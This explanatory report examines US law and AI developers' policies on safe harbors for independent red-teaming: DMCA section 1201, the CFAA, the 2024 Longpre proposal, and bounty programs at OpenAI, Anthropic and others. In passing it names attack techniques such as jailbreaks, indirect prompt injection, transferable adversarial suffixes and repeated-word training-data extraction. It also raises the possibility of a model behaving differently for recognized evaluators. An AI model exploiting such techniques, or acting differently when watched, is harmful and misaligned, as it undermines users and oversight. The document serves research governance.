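Dark Reading's *Library of Congress Offers AI Legal Guidance to Researchers* lists prompt injection among the techniques that do not violate the Act. Perlmutter's reasoning supports this if "prompt injection" means a jailbreak that the user types herself. She did not discuss indirect prompt injection through web pages or emails, copying a model's weights from the developer's machines, or decrypting data that the developer has encrypted. The statute lists decryption as an example of circumvention, so the recommendation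 would be of little help to a researcher who tried it.

### Whether the refusal was a partial win

The Librarian accepted Perlmutter's recommendation and left the exemption out of the final rule, as Levy reported in *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*. Some supporters of the exemption still welcomed the outcome. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the reasoning "actually good news", and HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* says it reduced researchers' legal risk. Both organizations had an interest in presenting the result favorably, because HackerOne had backed the petition and the Center had set up the Hacking Policy Council.

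Casey Ellis, founder of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, went further. Security Magazine quotes him as saying that good-faith researchers can now use the techniques in the recommendation "without fear of reprisal under DMCA".

This is too strong. An exemption would have given researchers who met its conditions a defense that courts had to accept. Perlmutter's reasons for refusing the exemption do not bind judges, though they may persuade them. Mondaq's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-opens The Door On The Copyright Office's AI Training Report* (2026) makes the same distinction about another of the Office's reports. Perlmutter also worded her conclusions cautiously and tied them to the evidence before her. A developer with better evidence about how its safeguards work could argue that its case is different.

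The developer could also cite *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), in which the Ninth Circuit held that anti-bot software in the online game World of Warcraft effectively controlled access to the live game, and that a company had violated section 1201 by selling a bot designed to evade it. A developer might claim that its bot detection works the same way, which would make rotating internet addresses riskier than Perlmutter suggested. But the comparison is limited because copyright clearly protects a game's images and sounds, but usually not a chatbot's answers.

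Despite these limits, a researcher sued by a developer can use the recommendation to show the judge that the Copyright Office considered conduct like hers and thought it was probably not circumvention. An exemption might have weakened that argument for people outside its terms. Perlmutter worried that granting one without good evidence would imply that those people were breaking the law, when they probably were not. She also saw no indication that the owners of hosted AI platforms had used section 1201 to deter this research. It therefore seems reasonable to call the recommendation a "partial win", though the risk was probably small to begin with.

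This reasoning does not remove the other legal barriers. Perlmutter treated repeat accounts and jailbreaks largely as breaches of contract, so the developer can still sue and ban the researcher. Opening another account after a ban seems fairly safe under section 1201, but it is among the riskier things an evaluator can do under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to *Dark Reading*'s summary, researchers can re-register without violating copyright law. That is probably right, but it could mislead someone who stops reading before the article quotes the Center's warning about the anti-hacking law.

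### The 2027 proceeding

Perlmutter invited researchers to try again in the next cycle if they could show that section 1201 was hindering them. In April 2026, the software hosting company GitHub was asking developers which section 1201 issues to prioritize, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026). The Office opened the proceeding in June, and petitions were due on 24 August.

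On 28 October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Its page *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives the title of only Class 8, which concerns bypassing locks on software to repair the devices that run it. The page therefore does not show whether anyone has renewed the request for AI research. Supporters of the ten classes have until 7 December to submit evidence, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and supporters may reply until 22 March. If nobody filed an AI petition by the August deadline, researchers will normally have to wait for the next cycle, which will decide on exemptions from 2030.

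Perlmutter is still the Register. The Trump administration tried to remove her in May 2025, but Mondaq reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to suspend an order keeping her in office while the case continues. A new AI petition would have a better chance if it identified a specific copyrighted program, explained how a particular safeguard controls access to it, and described at least one project that someone dropped because of section 1201.

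The security research exemption will probably continue. Blaze and Bellovin (2026), in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, asked the Copyright Office to renew it, and the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. In 2024, NTIA urged her to interpret the security exemption as covering at least some AI trustworthiness research. She declined, partly because nobody had used the proper procedure to request an expansion. She also noted that the exemption probably wouldn't help the researchers because of its condition about lawful acquisition or permission.

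## The 2024 proposal for legal and technical safe harbors

On 5 March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to make two commitments to outside researchers. Under a legal safe harbor, a developer would not sue over good-faith research that followed its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not suspend researchers' accounts for such research, or would restore them after a fair review. Both would cover tests for any flaw in a model, including attempts to obtain output that the usage policy forbids.

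An open letter accompanied the paper the same day, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed it. According to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024), the letter asked for a legal safe harbor and independent review of researchers' applications to evaluate models. This review would protect researchers who followed the rules from suspension and ease the concern that companies pick their own evaluators. In VentureBeat's *Experts call for legal safe harbor*, Sayash Kapoor, one of the paper's lead authors, accepts that companies may have good reasons to ban some uses but objects to terms that treat malicious users and safety researchers alike.

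### Earlier safe harbors

The proposal borrows most of its wording from computer security. Companies that want outsiders to report software flaws often publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells researchers what they may test, how to report a flaw and when they may publish it. Many also promise not to sue anyone who complies. In an October talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) pointed out that security researchers also have established reporting channels, Justice Department guidance and financial rewards. Google alone pays more than $12 million a year. People who find other kinds of flaws in AI models have almost nothing comparable.

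The other model came from social media research. In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, asked Facebook to change its terms so that journalists and researchers could collect data automatically and use test accounts. Facebook considered the idea for months and then refused, saying it could not tell good-faith uses of these tools from bad-faith ones.

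In January 2022 the Institute proposed a law that would not need Facebook's agreement. Its draft bill would bar civil claims and criminal liability for collecting certain information from a platform, such as public posts and advertisements. To qualify, a project would have to protect users' privacy, avoid materially burdening the platform and aim to inform the public about a matter of public concern. Anyone could rely on the bill, regardless of credentials, and a court would decide whether a project qualified. Three US senators included a nearly identical version in their own draft bill.

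Longpre and colleagues asked companies for voluntary promises, so their proposal lacked the force of law and the protection from prosecution that the Institute's bill would have provided. But they also proposed a technical safe harbor to protect researchers' accounts. The Institute's bill would have let platforms keep their technical barriers and build new ones, so it would not have stopped Facebook from closing a researcher's account.

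### The legal safe harbor

The developer's basic commitment is not to threaten or bring legal action against anyone who does good-faith research and complies with its disclosure policy. Including threats is useful because a lawyer's letter is often enough to stop a graduate student. The paper then lists four more specific promises.

Under the proposal, the developer promises not to bring claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act against researchers who bypass measures that protect its services. This removes the risk that the developer will demand up to $2,500 for each jailbreak prompt. The developer gives up little, since the Copyright Office later concluded that section 1201 of the Act probably does not cover most of this research.

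The developer also declares that it considers the research "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws. This matters more, because the dispute over jailbreaks is largely about whether the tester exceeded her authorization. But the suggested wording refers to "your security research", although the proposal is meant to cover all safety research. A developer that copied the sentence unchanged could argue that it had authorized a search for leaked customer data but not a test for racial bias. Deleting "security" would solve this problem.

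The developer also waives any terms of use or usage policies that would prohibit the research, but only for that research. A researcher could then ask a chatbot 200 questions about suicide methods, or deliberately bypass its safeguards, without breaching her contract. The ban on training a competing model would probably still apply, because she can test a model without training another. The waiver binds only the developer that makes it, so a researcher who reaches the model through a cloud provider is still bound by the provider's terms.

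Finally, if anyone else takes legal action against the researcher, the developer will take steps to make it known that she acted in good faith. This might help her if a film studio sued over images she had generated during a test, but it would not cover her legal fees.

The word "indemnifying" in the abstract of the March 2024 paper is misleading, because to indemnify someone is to promise to cover their losses, and none of the listed commitments does that. The open letter used the same word. *Position*, the version that Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) presented at a machine learning conference that July, accurately uses "protecting" instead. An indemnity would be far more valuable than these commitments to a freelance artist facing a studio's lawyers, but few companies would offer one to strangers whose tests they had not seen.

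The list also lacks a promise not to report researchers to the authorities, so a developer could arguably keep every promise on it and still refer a researcher to the police. HackerOne's standard safe harbor for security research, which the paper cites as a resource, includes such a promise.

### Whether authorization also protects against prosecution

Longpre and colleagues say that a company's safe harbor would protect researchers from civil but not criminal liability. No company can stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, but under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a safe harbor may also give researchers some protection from criminal liability.

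The Knight First Amendment Institute explains that civil and criminal liability under the Act both depend on authorization, and the owner of a computer normally decides who has it. If a developer has announced in advance that it authorizes certain research, prosecutors would have great difficulty proving that someone who did that research lacked permission. A promise not to sue is weaker because it only rules out a lawsuit by the developer, and research that violated the Act would still violate it.

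Similar reasoning could apply to section 1201, which defines circumvention as acting without the copyright owner's authority. The proposal's wording rules out only claims by the developer, so developers could protect researchers better by also expressly authorizing the circumvention.

This defense rests on one developer's permission, so it would not cover access to another company's machines or separate crimes, such as generating illegal images. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments issue guidance or create their own safe harbors for testing that involves illegal content. They wrote the proposal for US law, so a British researcher would want the developer to mention the UK's Computer Misuse Act as well.

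It is less clear what happens to a researcher who breaks one of the conditions. If she tests a system that the policy excludes, she never had permission to test it. But she might test a permitted system and then publish after 60 days when she had agreed to wait 90. It would be odd if publishing early made her earlier access a crime, though a developer could argue that its permission depended on compliance with the whole policy. A well-drafted policy would state that a later breach can end the developer's promise not to sue her but does not undo the authorization.

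Developers can also withdraw a voluntary promise. Withdrawing it retroactively would be difficult, because the research was authorized when it took place, and a court might hold a developer to a promise on which a researcher had reasonably relied. AI developers could copy HackerOne's wording, which expressly protects activity that takes place while the program is active. Even then, if a developer withdrew its promise partway through a multi-year study of a model, the researchers would have to stop or continue at their own risk.

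In *ARVA Announces Support for Open Letter on Voluntary Safe Harbor Protections*, Blili-Hamelin, Anderson and colleagues, writing for a nonprofit that works on AI flaws, support starting with voluntary programs anyway because they think these could help organizations learn to turn reports of harm into fixes. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) go further in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, saying that policymakers should require safe harbors if companies do not adopt them.

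### The technical safe harbor

A developer that had made every legal promise could still close a researcher's account. The technical safe harbor is meant to prevent this, but its language is softer. The developer would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts that researchers use in good faith. It would also agree not to limit research merely because the results might hurt the company. It would offer an access program with independent and timely review and a transparent appeals process, and it would reinstate researchers it had wrongly suspended.

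Longpre and colleagues want trusted outside organizations to decide who gets access. A university or nonprofit would approve researchers in its network and give them API keys, which are codes that identify a customer's software to the developer. The developer could trace each prompt to the organization that issued the key, and the organization would be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who study Meta's user data. Longpre and colleagues suggest turning to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government program that gives researchers computing power and other support, to choose the first partners.

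This partly answers the objection that screening researchers is costly, because partner organizations would do most of the screening. But they would need staff for it, and a university held responsible for misuse might reject the projects that look most dangerous, which are often the ones a safe harbor should protect. Longpre and colleagues also warn that a developer could accept only a few partners, or leave out organizations that had criticized it.

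A developer that does not want to delegate could instead review suspensions afterwards. The paper's appendix combines this review with registration. Before starting, researchers would submit their names, API keys, affiliations, topics and timetable, and list any sensitive subjects that would violate the usage policy. If the developer's systems later flagged an account, the developer would look for a matching form and could suspend the account if it found none.

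If the developer found a form, it would check whether the researcher belonged to a recognized institution, whether her prompts matched her stated plan, and whether she had violated the disclosure policy. If it still had concerns, it could suspend her, but it would have to explain why to her institution or supervisor. She could then appeal within a fixed time, such as 30 days, ideally to an impartial outside reviewer.

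Registration gives the developer information it cannot get from the prompts. In the earlier example, a filter flagged about 2,000 accounts, of which 90 belonged to evaluators. If 80 of the evaluators had registered, the developer could start with their 80 forms instead of investigating all 2,000 accounts. An attacker could also file a form, but he would need a recognized institution to vouch for him, which is much harder than telling a chatbot that he is a researcher.

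The institutional requirement would exclude Reid Southen, one of the paper's authors. He is a freelance artist, so under the appendix's criteria Midjourney could have suspended him even if it had adopted the safe harbor. A journalist who works alone would also be excluded. In their 2025 brief, Klyman and colleagues describe the technical safe harbor as protection for "vetted researchers", which states the restriction more plainly. An artists' association or press organization could vouch for independent artists and journalists, but someone would have to persuade developers to recognize it.

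A 30-day appeal is also slow for research on a product that changes often. The developer may replace the model a researcher is testing before she gets her account back. Keeping her account open during the appeal, perhaps with tighter limits, would help, but the proposal does not require this.

The proposal does not require developers to switch off their safeguards. A developer's model can refuse to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, and the developer can still leave the user's account open. This is ideal for researchers who measure refusals, because they need the safeguards running. The paper is a little ambiguous here, since it refers at one point to protecting accounts from "moderation" as well as suspension. Klyman and colleagues also want relief from rate limits, which would help with large tests but cost the developer money.

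### What researchers would have to do

To qualify for either safe harbor, researchers would have to follow rules that are mostly familiar from software security. According to Longpre and colleagues, they should:

- test only the systems that the policy covers;
- report vulnerabilities promptly;
- keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days after the report, or for as long as releasing them would be illegal;
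- avoid violating privacy, disrupting systems, destroying data or harming other users' experience;
- leave other people's data alone and, if a flaw exposes some, stop testing, report it immediately and delete every copy.

The waiting period gives a developer time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. In 2023, for example, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it reproduce text from its training data, including personal details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published in late November. The deadline also protects researchers, because the developer cannot delay publication indefinitely by not fixing the flaw.

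The same delay makes much less sense for flaws that nobody can exploit. If a researcher reported on 1 September that a chatbot was giving voters the wrong polling places, the 90 days would end on 30 November, after the US election. Secrecy would not protect anyone, because the victims would be ordinary users who believed the answers. The duty covers only the "details" of a vulnerability, so the researcher could perhaps warn the public in general terms, but a cautious researcher would hesitate. A policy could avoid this problem by requiring silence only where publication would help an attacker.

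Waiting also puts researchers at a professional disadvantage. Longpre says he has heard from academics who want to post their results before somebody else does. A researcher who waits three months might see a competitor publish the same jailbreak without telling the developer.

For dangerous jailbreaks, however, 90 days may be too short. A software company can usually fix the faulty code and distribute an update, but an AI developer may block one jailbreak and find that a paraphrase still works, so a published method can remain useful to attackers for a long time. Researchers can reduce the harm by publishing success rates and a general description, and giving the working prompts only to people who need to check the result. The proposal does not require this. The only reason it gives for secrecy after the agreed period is that publication would be illegal, and publishing a method for extracting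 weapons instructions may be legal.

The duty to delete other people's data rightly protects those people, but it leaves researchers with little proof if the developer later denies the flaw. They should at least be able to keep a redacted record of what happened.

### Whether the argument holds

The argument for adopting both safe harbors rests on four claims:

1. Outsiders find important flaws in deployed models that developers and their chosen testers miss.
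2. Fear of lawsuits and suspensions prevents some of this research.
3. Conditional promises would remove much of the fear.
4. Malicious users would not benefit enough to outweigh the gains.

The published flaws that Longpre and colleagues cite are good evidence that outside researchers find important problems. But researchers found these flaws without the protection the paper proposes, so the flaws don't show how much more outside testing a safe harbor would produce.

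The evidence of deterrence is weaker because it consists mainly of accounts from researchers who wanted the protection. Even if few projects are lost, that is only a weak argument against a promise that places little burden on the developer. An expensive system of reviewers and appeals, however, would be hard to justify if only a handful of people used it.

The promises would probably reassure researchers who fear legal action by the developer or losing their accounts. But Longpre mentions that some researchers also worry about hurting their chances of getting a job at the companies they test, and no disclosure policy can do much about that.

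The most serious objection, raised by Facebook, is that bad actors will claim to be researchers. The Knight First Amendment Institute replied that the law already distinguishes between the two, for instance by allowing medical research on sensitive health records. The comparison only partly helps, because medical researchers normally need approval before they see the records, while an uninvited tester starts without telling anyone.

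Longpre and colleagues take a better reply for lawsuits from the Institute's proposal. A court would judge the person's conduct after the fact. Someone who stole customer data and tried to sell it could not show that he had reported the flaw, protected people's privacy and deleted his copies, so the safe harbor would not protect him and the developer could still sue.

Judging conduct after the fact works less well for account suspensions than for legal claims. A developer has to decide whether to suspend a suspicious user during the conversation and cannot wait 90 days to see whether the user reports a flaw. Some answers are also dangerous as soon as the user has them. Someone who obtained real instructions for a weapon would still know how to build it after reporting the flaw. The case for the legal safe harbor is therefore stronger, while the technical one depends on advance registration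 and on keeping safeguards active. Longpre and colleagues admit that others may weigh the risk of misuse differently, and they call for more research on the tradeoff.

### Who decides what good faith means

When the paper appeared, Meta and Anthropic offered safe harbors for security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition of a legal safe harbor is removing this power. A developer that has it can promise not to sue good-faith researchers, then decide that a researcher whose report embarrassed it had not acted in good faith.

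The proposal's list of commitments includes restoring accounts if good-faith research is "found to have been penalized", but it doesn't specify who, if not the developer, would make that finding. The body of the paper suggests an independent reviewer for suspensions, though only as an ideal. For lawsuits, the proposal's summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute says that researchers must be able to justify their actions in court. That is much better than leaving the decision to the developer, but a researcher would get a ruling only after being sued, and she would have to pay for her defense in the meantime. Under OpenAI's consumer terms, a private arbitrator might well decide the matter instead of a judge. A developer could save both sides some money by agreeing to consult an independent panel before suing.

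Whoever decides whether research was done in good faith would start from Longpre and colleagues' widened version of the Justice Department's definition. The definition is partly circular, since it describes good faith as using a computer solely for "good-faith testing". Its useful requirements are that the work be designed to avoid harm and that the results primarily serve security or safety. These are easy to apply to a professor who reports a jailbreak and publishes a paper, but harder to apply to people with other motives.

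One such person works for a competitor. Suppose a rival developer finds a jailbreak, reports it, waits 90 days and publishes it just before a major product launch. Its motive is partly commercial, but the public learns the same thing it would have learned from the professor. Because the definition requires only that safety be the primary use of the results, a mixed motive does not necessarily disqualify the test. The rival would have a much weaker claim if it kept the finding secret and used it in sales meetings. The Knight Institute's draft bill is stricter and would deny protection if the rival used the information for anything except informing the public. In either case, a company would probably not count as a recognized research institution under the appendix, so it could lose its account. That seems acceptable, since a large competitor can protect its own interests.

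It is harder to say whether the safe harbor should cover someone gathering evidence for a lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues cite OpenAI's hacking accusation against The New York Times as proof that researchers need a safe harbor. Yet the Times would struggle to meet the proposal's definition, which requires researchers to use their results primarily for safety. VentureBeat reports that the newspaper's lawyer told the press it was looking for evidence of copying, and it is doubtful that this qualifies. A future plaintiff would also be reluctant to report the problem and wait, because the developer could change the model before a court saw it. Longpre and colleagues note that Llama 2's licence went further and ended a user's access if she used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

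Judging litigants by how they tested the model would make more sense. If they used their own accounts, harmed nobody and kept private information out of public filings, their hope of winning damages does not make the test more dangerous. The developer could still contest the evidence in court, where the litigants would have to explain how they obtained the outputs. To protect them, a safe harbor would have to drop the requirement that safety be the primary purpose, or count exposing unlawful behavior as safety research.

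The third difficult case is a tester who hides her identity because the system might behave differently if it recognized her. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them, and researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads. An AI developer could, in principle, give known evaluators a more careful version of its model.

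A researcher can conceal her identity in this way and still act in good faith. The Knight First Amendment Institute's proposed safe harbor expressly protected research accounts if the researcher took reasonable measures to avoid misleading the platform's users, and it did not require her to identify herself to the platform. Longpre and colleagues' legal safe harbor never mentions false names, but it could also cover her because it waives conflicting terms and leaves her conduct to be judged afterwards.

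The proposal's registration system would not work for a researcher who needs her accounts to look like ordinary ones, because she would have to give the developer her name and API key before she began. If a university issued the keys, the developer would not see her name but would still know that the traffic came from researchers. It would be better for the university to keep a confidential record of her ordinary accounts and show the developer an account's entry only if the developer flagged that account. The account would then lose its anonymity, but the results she had already collected would still be sound.

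### Reporting flaws that affect several developers

The 2024 proposal assumes that a researcher finds a flaw in one company's model and reports it to that company. But AI models often share weaknesses. In 2023 Zou and colleagues developed adversarial suffixes on openly available models and found that the suffixes also worked against chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. According to Longpre, a researcher who finds a shared flaw has to find the right person's email address at each company and may not know which other products use a vulnerable model.

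*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by Longpre, Klyman and more than 30 co-authors, proposed a standard flaw report that identifies the system and its version, describes the problem and includes the evidence needed to reproduce it. Developers could sort such reports faster than emails and social media posts. The paper also proposed that developers run disclosure programs that accept a wide range of flaws, not only security holes, and combine these programs with legal safe harbors.

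They also proposed a shared center that would pass each report to every developer it might concern. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done similar work for software since 1988. The proposed center could also set the date when the waiting period ends. Companies need a common date because, if one fixes a shared jailbreak in two weeks and announces it, attackers can try the same method on those still working on a fix.

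The standard report would modestly help uninvited evaluators, because an independent record of when and how they reported a flaw would be good evidence that they had followed the rules. Developers would not have to read it or fix anything. The center would hold working attacks on many companies' models and would need to guard them well. It would also have to decide who counts as affected by a flaw. A jailbreak that works on an openly available model may affect thousands of businesses with products built on it, and telling all of them in confidence would be close to publishing the jailbreak.

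## What AI developers have promised and done

No major developer is known to have adopted both safe harbors proposed in 2024. OpenAI extended its legal protection to research on how its models behave, while Anthropic still promises protection only for research on conventional security flaws. Both companies have expanded their programs for testers they select.

### The position in early 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the published policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They credited OpenAI, Google and Meta with bug bounties. No company got full marks for its safe harbor, which required protecting research on a model's behavior as well as its security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got partial marks. The paper's main text also mentions a safe harbor at Google and a bounty at Anthropic, but its table shows neither.

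Cohere had no safe harbor, but its usage policy allowed "intentional stress testing" and adversarial attacks. Users had to report any forbidden output immediately and could use it only to document the attack responsibly. This permission was probably more useful to someone planning a jailbreak study than a safe harbor that covered only security flaws, although Cohere made no promise about lawsuits.

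Only OpenAI and Anthropic explained in some detail how they enforced their usage policies. Anthropic gave no specific reasons for suspensions and had no known appeals process, so a suspended researcher might not know what she had done wrong or how to challenge the decision.

Several of these companies had publicly welcomed outside scrutiny. OpenAI wrote in its publication policy that it was important for "the broader world" to be able to evaluate its products, and Meta said external red teams were helping it improve its AI. Longpre and colleagues could not tell how OpenAI's statement fit with its terms of service.

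### OpenAI

In late January 2024, before the proposal was published, OpenAI read an early draft and added "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" to its safe harbor. Longpre and colleagues considered the revised policy the closest to a full legal safe harbor at any of the seven companies, but found its scope unclear.

By November 2025, OpenAI's bug bounty rules on the Bugcrowd platform promised safe harbor for "model issues research" that followed the policy. The rules authorized compliant testing and overrode any conflicting agreement. A researcher who jailbreaks ChatGPT could therefore argue that OpenAI's ban on bypassing safeguards doesn't apply to her.

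She could not be certain, because the same rules put jailbreaks "strictly out of scope" and limited researchers to testing in-scope systems. The best reading is that researchers earn no reward for jailbreaks but still receive legal protection, since otherwise the separate promise about model issues would protect almost nothing. The reporting instructions are also confusing, because researchers had to use Bugcrowd to communicate about vulnerabilities but a different form to report model issues.

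The November 2026 usage policies add to the uncertainty because they forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and are newer than these bounty rules. If OpenAI has kept the sentence giving the bounty rules precedence, the researcher has a good argument that they still protect her. She could ask for written confirmation, and OpenAI says its disclosure policy explains how to request authorization. But asking would alert the company to her test and give it a chance to refuse.

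OpenAI also requires researchers to keep the details of a vulnerability confidential until its security team authorizes their release, which it aims to do within 90 days. The 2024 proposal would let researchers publish once an agreed period had passed. Under OpenAI's rules, if the company misses its target, they must keep waiting or publish and risk losing the safe harbor. It is unclear whether this requirement applies to every fault in a model's answers. For example, a finding that ChatGPT recommends lower salaries for women is a model issue, but it may not be a "vulnerability".

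On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a second public bounty for safety problems that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. For example, a researcher can report text that hijacks another person's AI agent and makes it leak private information, if the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI also accepts reports of ways to extract proprietary information about a model's reasoning, bypass the company's controls on automated use or evade a ban. Its ordinary terms forbid much of this conduct, so the program gives outsiders a legitimate way to investigate these problems.

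SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's new program follows the rules of its security bounty, with several additions. The same safe harbor therefore presumably applies. Jailbreaks are still out of scope. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a discrete fix, which would be hard to show for most findings about bias.

OpenAI's older bounty had rewarded 409 security vulnerabilities since April 2023, or about a dozen a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI evidently deals with outside security testers routinely, but the figure doesn't show how it treats people who test its models' outputs.

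### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated on 14 February 2025, commits the company not to take legal action over good-faith security research. The policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and problems with the content of prompts and answers. Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith if researchers follow its rules, but it keeps "final and sole discretion" to decide who is acting in good faith, the power that Longpre and colleagues most wanted developers to give up.

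The public bug bounty policy that Anthropic posted on 7 May 2026 repeats the promise and the reservation, and again puts jailbreaks out of scope. Anthropic still asks people to report jailbreaks by email, with enough detail to reproduce them, and has a public form for universal jailbreaks, which work across many different harmful requests.

Anthropic forbids researchers to bypass Claude's safeguards without prior authorization, but it also invites them to submit working examples of jailbreaks. A researcher who submits one without authorization gives the company proof that she broke its rules, and the promise not to sue does not clearly cover her. Anthropic has a reason to be lenient, since punishing people who report jailbreaks would discourage reports. It could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that protects anyone who finds a jailbreak responsibly and reports it.

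Even for security research, Anthropic promises less than the 2024 proposal asked for. It does not state that the research is authorized under anti-hacking law, so its promise would offer researchers limited protection from prosecution. It also does not waive conflicting terms or promise to keep accounts open. Researchers must comply with all applicable laws to be presumed to have acted in good faith. If Anthropic claimed that a test had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the researcher could therefore lose the presumption when she needed it.

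Anthropic also requires that researchers test for the "sole purpose" of finding a vulnerability and reporting it to the company. A professor normally wants to publish her findings too. Anthropic says it fully supports the right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, so it would probably not object to her having this second purpose. But she must wait for written confirmation before disclosing anything, and Anthropic sets no deadline for giving it.

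The 2026 bounty policy requires participants to create their accounts with a HackerOne email address and attach their HackerOne username to every request. Like the registration system in the 2024 proposal, this is unsuitable for anyone who needs to see how Claude responds to an ordinary customer.

If Anthropic changes the policy, the version in force when a researcher disclosed a vulnerability continues to apply to that vulnerability.

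### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google extended its bug bounty to generative AI in 2023. Its *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* explained that these systems raise different concerns from traditional software, such as unfair bias and model manipulation, and that outsiders could help find new vulnerabilities. *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Google accepted reports of prompt attacks, training data extraction and model theft, but excluded jailbreaks. An offer to pay for certain attacks implies permission to attempt them, but it gives little assurance to someone whose test falls outside the list.

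In early 2024, Meta's safe harbor covered privacy and security problems in Llama 2, such as getting the model to leak its training data. Meta, like Anthropic, kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. Its bounty program was still limited to privacy and security in July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. This limit matters less to researchers who download a Llama model than to those who test a service that Meta hosts.

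By December 2024, Microsoft was offering $4,000 to $30,000 for vulnerabilities in its Copilot assistant. A separate safe harbor policy applied to the bounty, but it is unclear whether that policy protects people who study Copilot's answers.

In a contact file valid until June 2026, xAI asked people to email reports of jailbreaks to its safety team and to submit security bugs through its HackerOne program. Publishing an email address is useful, but it does not commit xAI to anything when it receives a report.

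### The six companies compared

The scope column describes a company's bounty when the scope of its safe harbor is unknown. The appeals column covers processes open to any user, since none of the companies is known to have one specifically for researchers. "Not established" entries are as of December 2026.

| Company | Promise not to sue | Scope | Waiver of terms | Who judges good faith | Protection from suspension | Appeal | Freedom to publish |
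|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, as "safe harbor" (Nov 2025) | Security and model behavior (Nov 2025) | Bounty rules override conflicting agreements (Nov 2025) | Not established | Not established | Yes (Jan 2026) | After OpenAI authorizes it, with a 90-day target (Nov 2025) |
| Anthropic | Yes (May 2026) | Security only (May 2026) | None stated (May 2026) | Anthropic alone (May 2026) | None stated (May 2026) | None found (early 2024); current position not established | After written confirmation, with no deadline (May 2026) |
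| Google | None found (early 2024); current position not established | Bounty covers some attacks on models, but not jailbreaks (Jul 2025) | Exceptions at Google's discretion (Dec 2024) | Not established | Not established | Yes (late 2026) | Not established |
| Meta | Yes (early 2024) | Privacy and security (Jul 2025) | Not established | Meta alone (early 2024) | Not established | None found (early 2024); current position not established | Not established |
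| Microsoft | Has a safe harbor policy; wording not established (Dec 2024) | Bounty covers Copilot vulnerabilities; model behavior not established (Dec 2024) | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| xAI | Not established | Bounty covers security; model safety reports go by email (mid-2026) | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

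None of the six companies is known to have promised to keep researchers' accounts open, which is the largest gap between their policies and the 2024 proposal. An ordinary appeal may correct a mistake, but it may not help a researcher who did send forbidden prompts and wants the company to accept her reason.

In February 2025, Klyman and colleagues wrote that few companies actively protected third-party research. OpenAI's safe harbor is the main exception among these six companies, at least on paper. The table compares written commitments, some of them old, and a company may treat researchers better or worse than its policy suggests.

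### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard commitment that organizations can adopt instead of drafting their own (HackerOne, 2026). Adopters agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, not to take legal action over it, to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorized work.

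HackerOne says its AI safe harbor covers testing of behavior unique to AI systems, including unintended outputs and "safety bypasses", which would include jailbreaks. The company's definition of good-faith security research closely follows the Justice Department's, which focuses on a "security flaw or vulnerability", but the AI safe harbor is meant to protect good-faith research that does not count as traditional security work. A test for biased answers could qualify if the researcher took care to avoid harm. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*) that the department's policy did not necessarily apply to all AI research and that the company had asked the department for further guidance.

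These commitments largely match the legal half of the 2024 proposal, and HackerOne lists *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* among the recommendations it followed. HackerOne's guidance is more specific on two points. Adopters should try to agree with the researcher on whether the research was in good faith and, if that fails, look to best practices and standards rather than decide alone. They also may not retroactively withdraw protection from research that qualified. HackerOne does not name anyone to settle a disagreement that persists, so a researcher might still have to go to court.

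The framework has no equivalent of the technical safe harbor, so an adopter could still close the researcher's account.

It also applies only to AI systems that the adopter owns or controls. Suppose a bank adopts it for a customer service chatbot built on Claude. The bank can authorize a researcher to look for ways to make the chatbot reveal account details, but it cannot waive Anthropic's usage policy or promise that Anthropic will not sue. Even if many banks, airlines and retailers adopted it, that would do little for people who want to test the underlying models, unless the developers adopted it too.

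Displaying HackerOne's badge does not change which systems a company's existing program lets outsiders test. A developer could show the badge on its program page while leaving its main chatbot off the list of covered systems, so researchers would need to check that list before relying on the badge.

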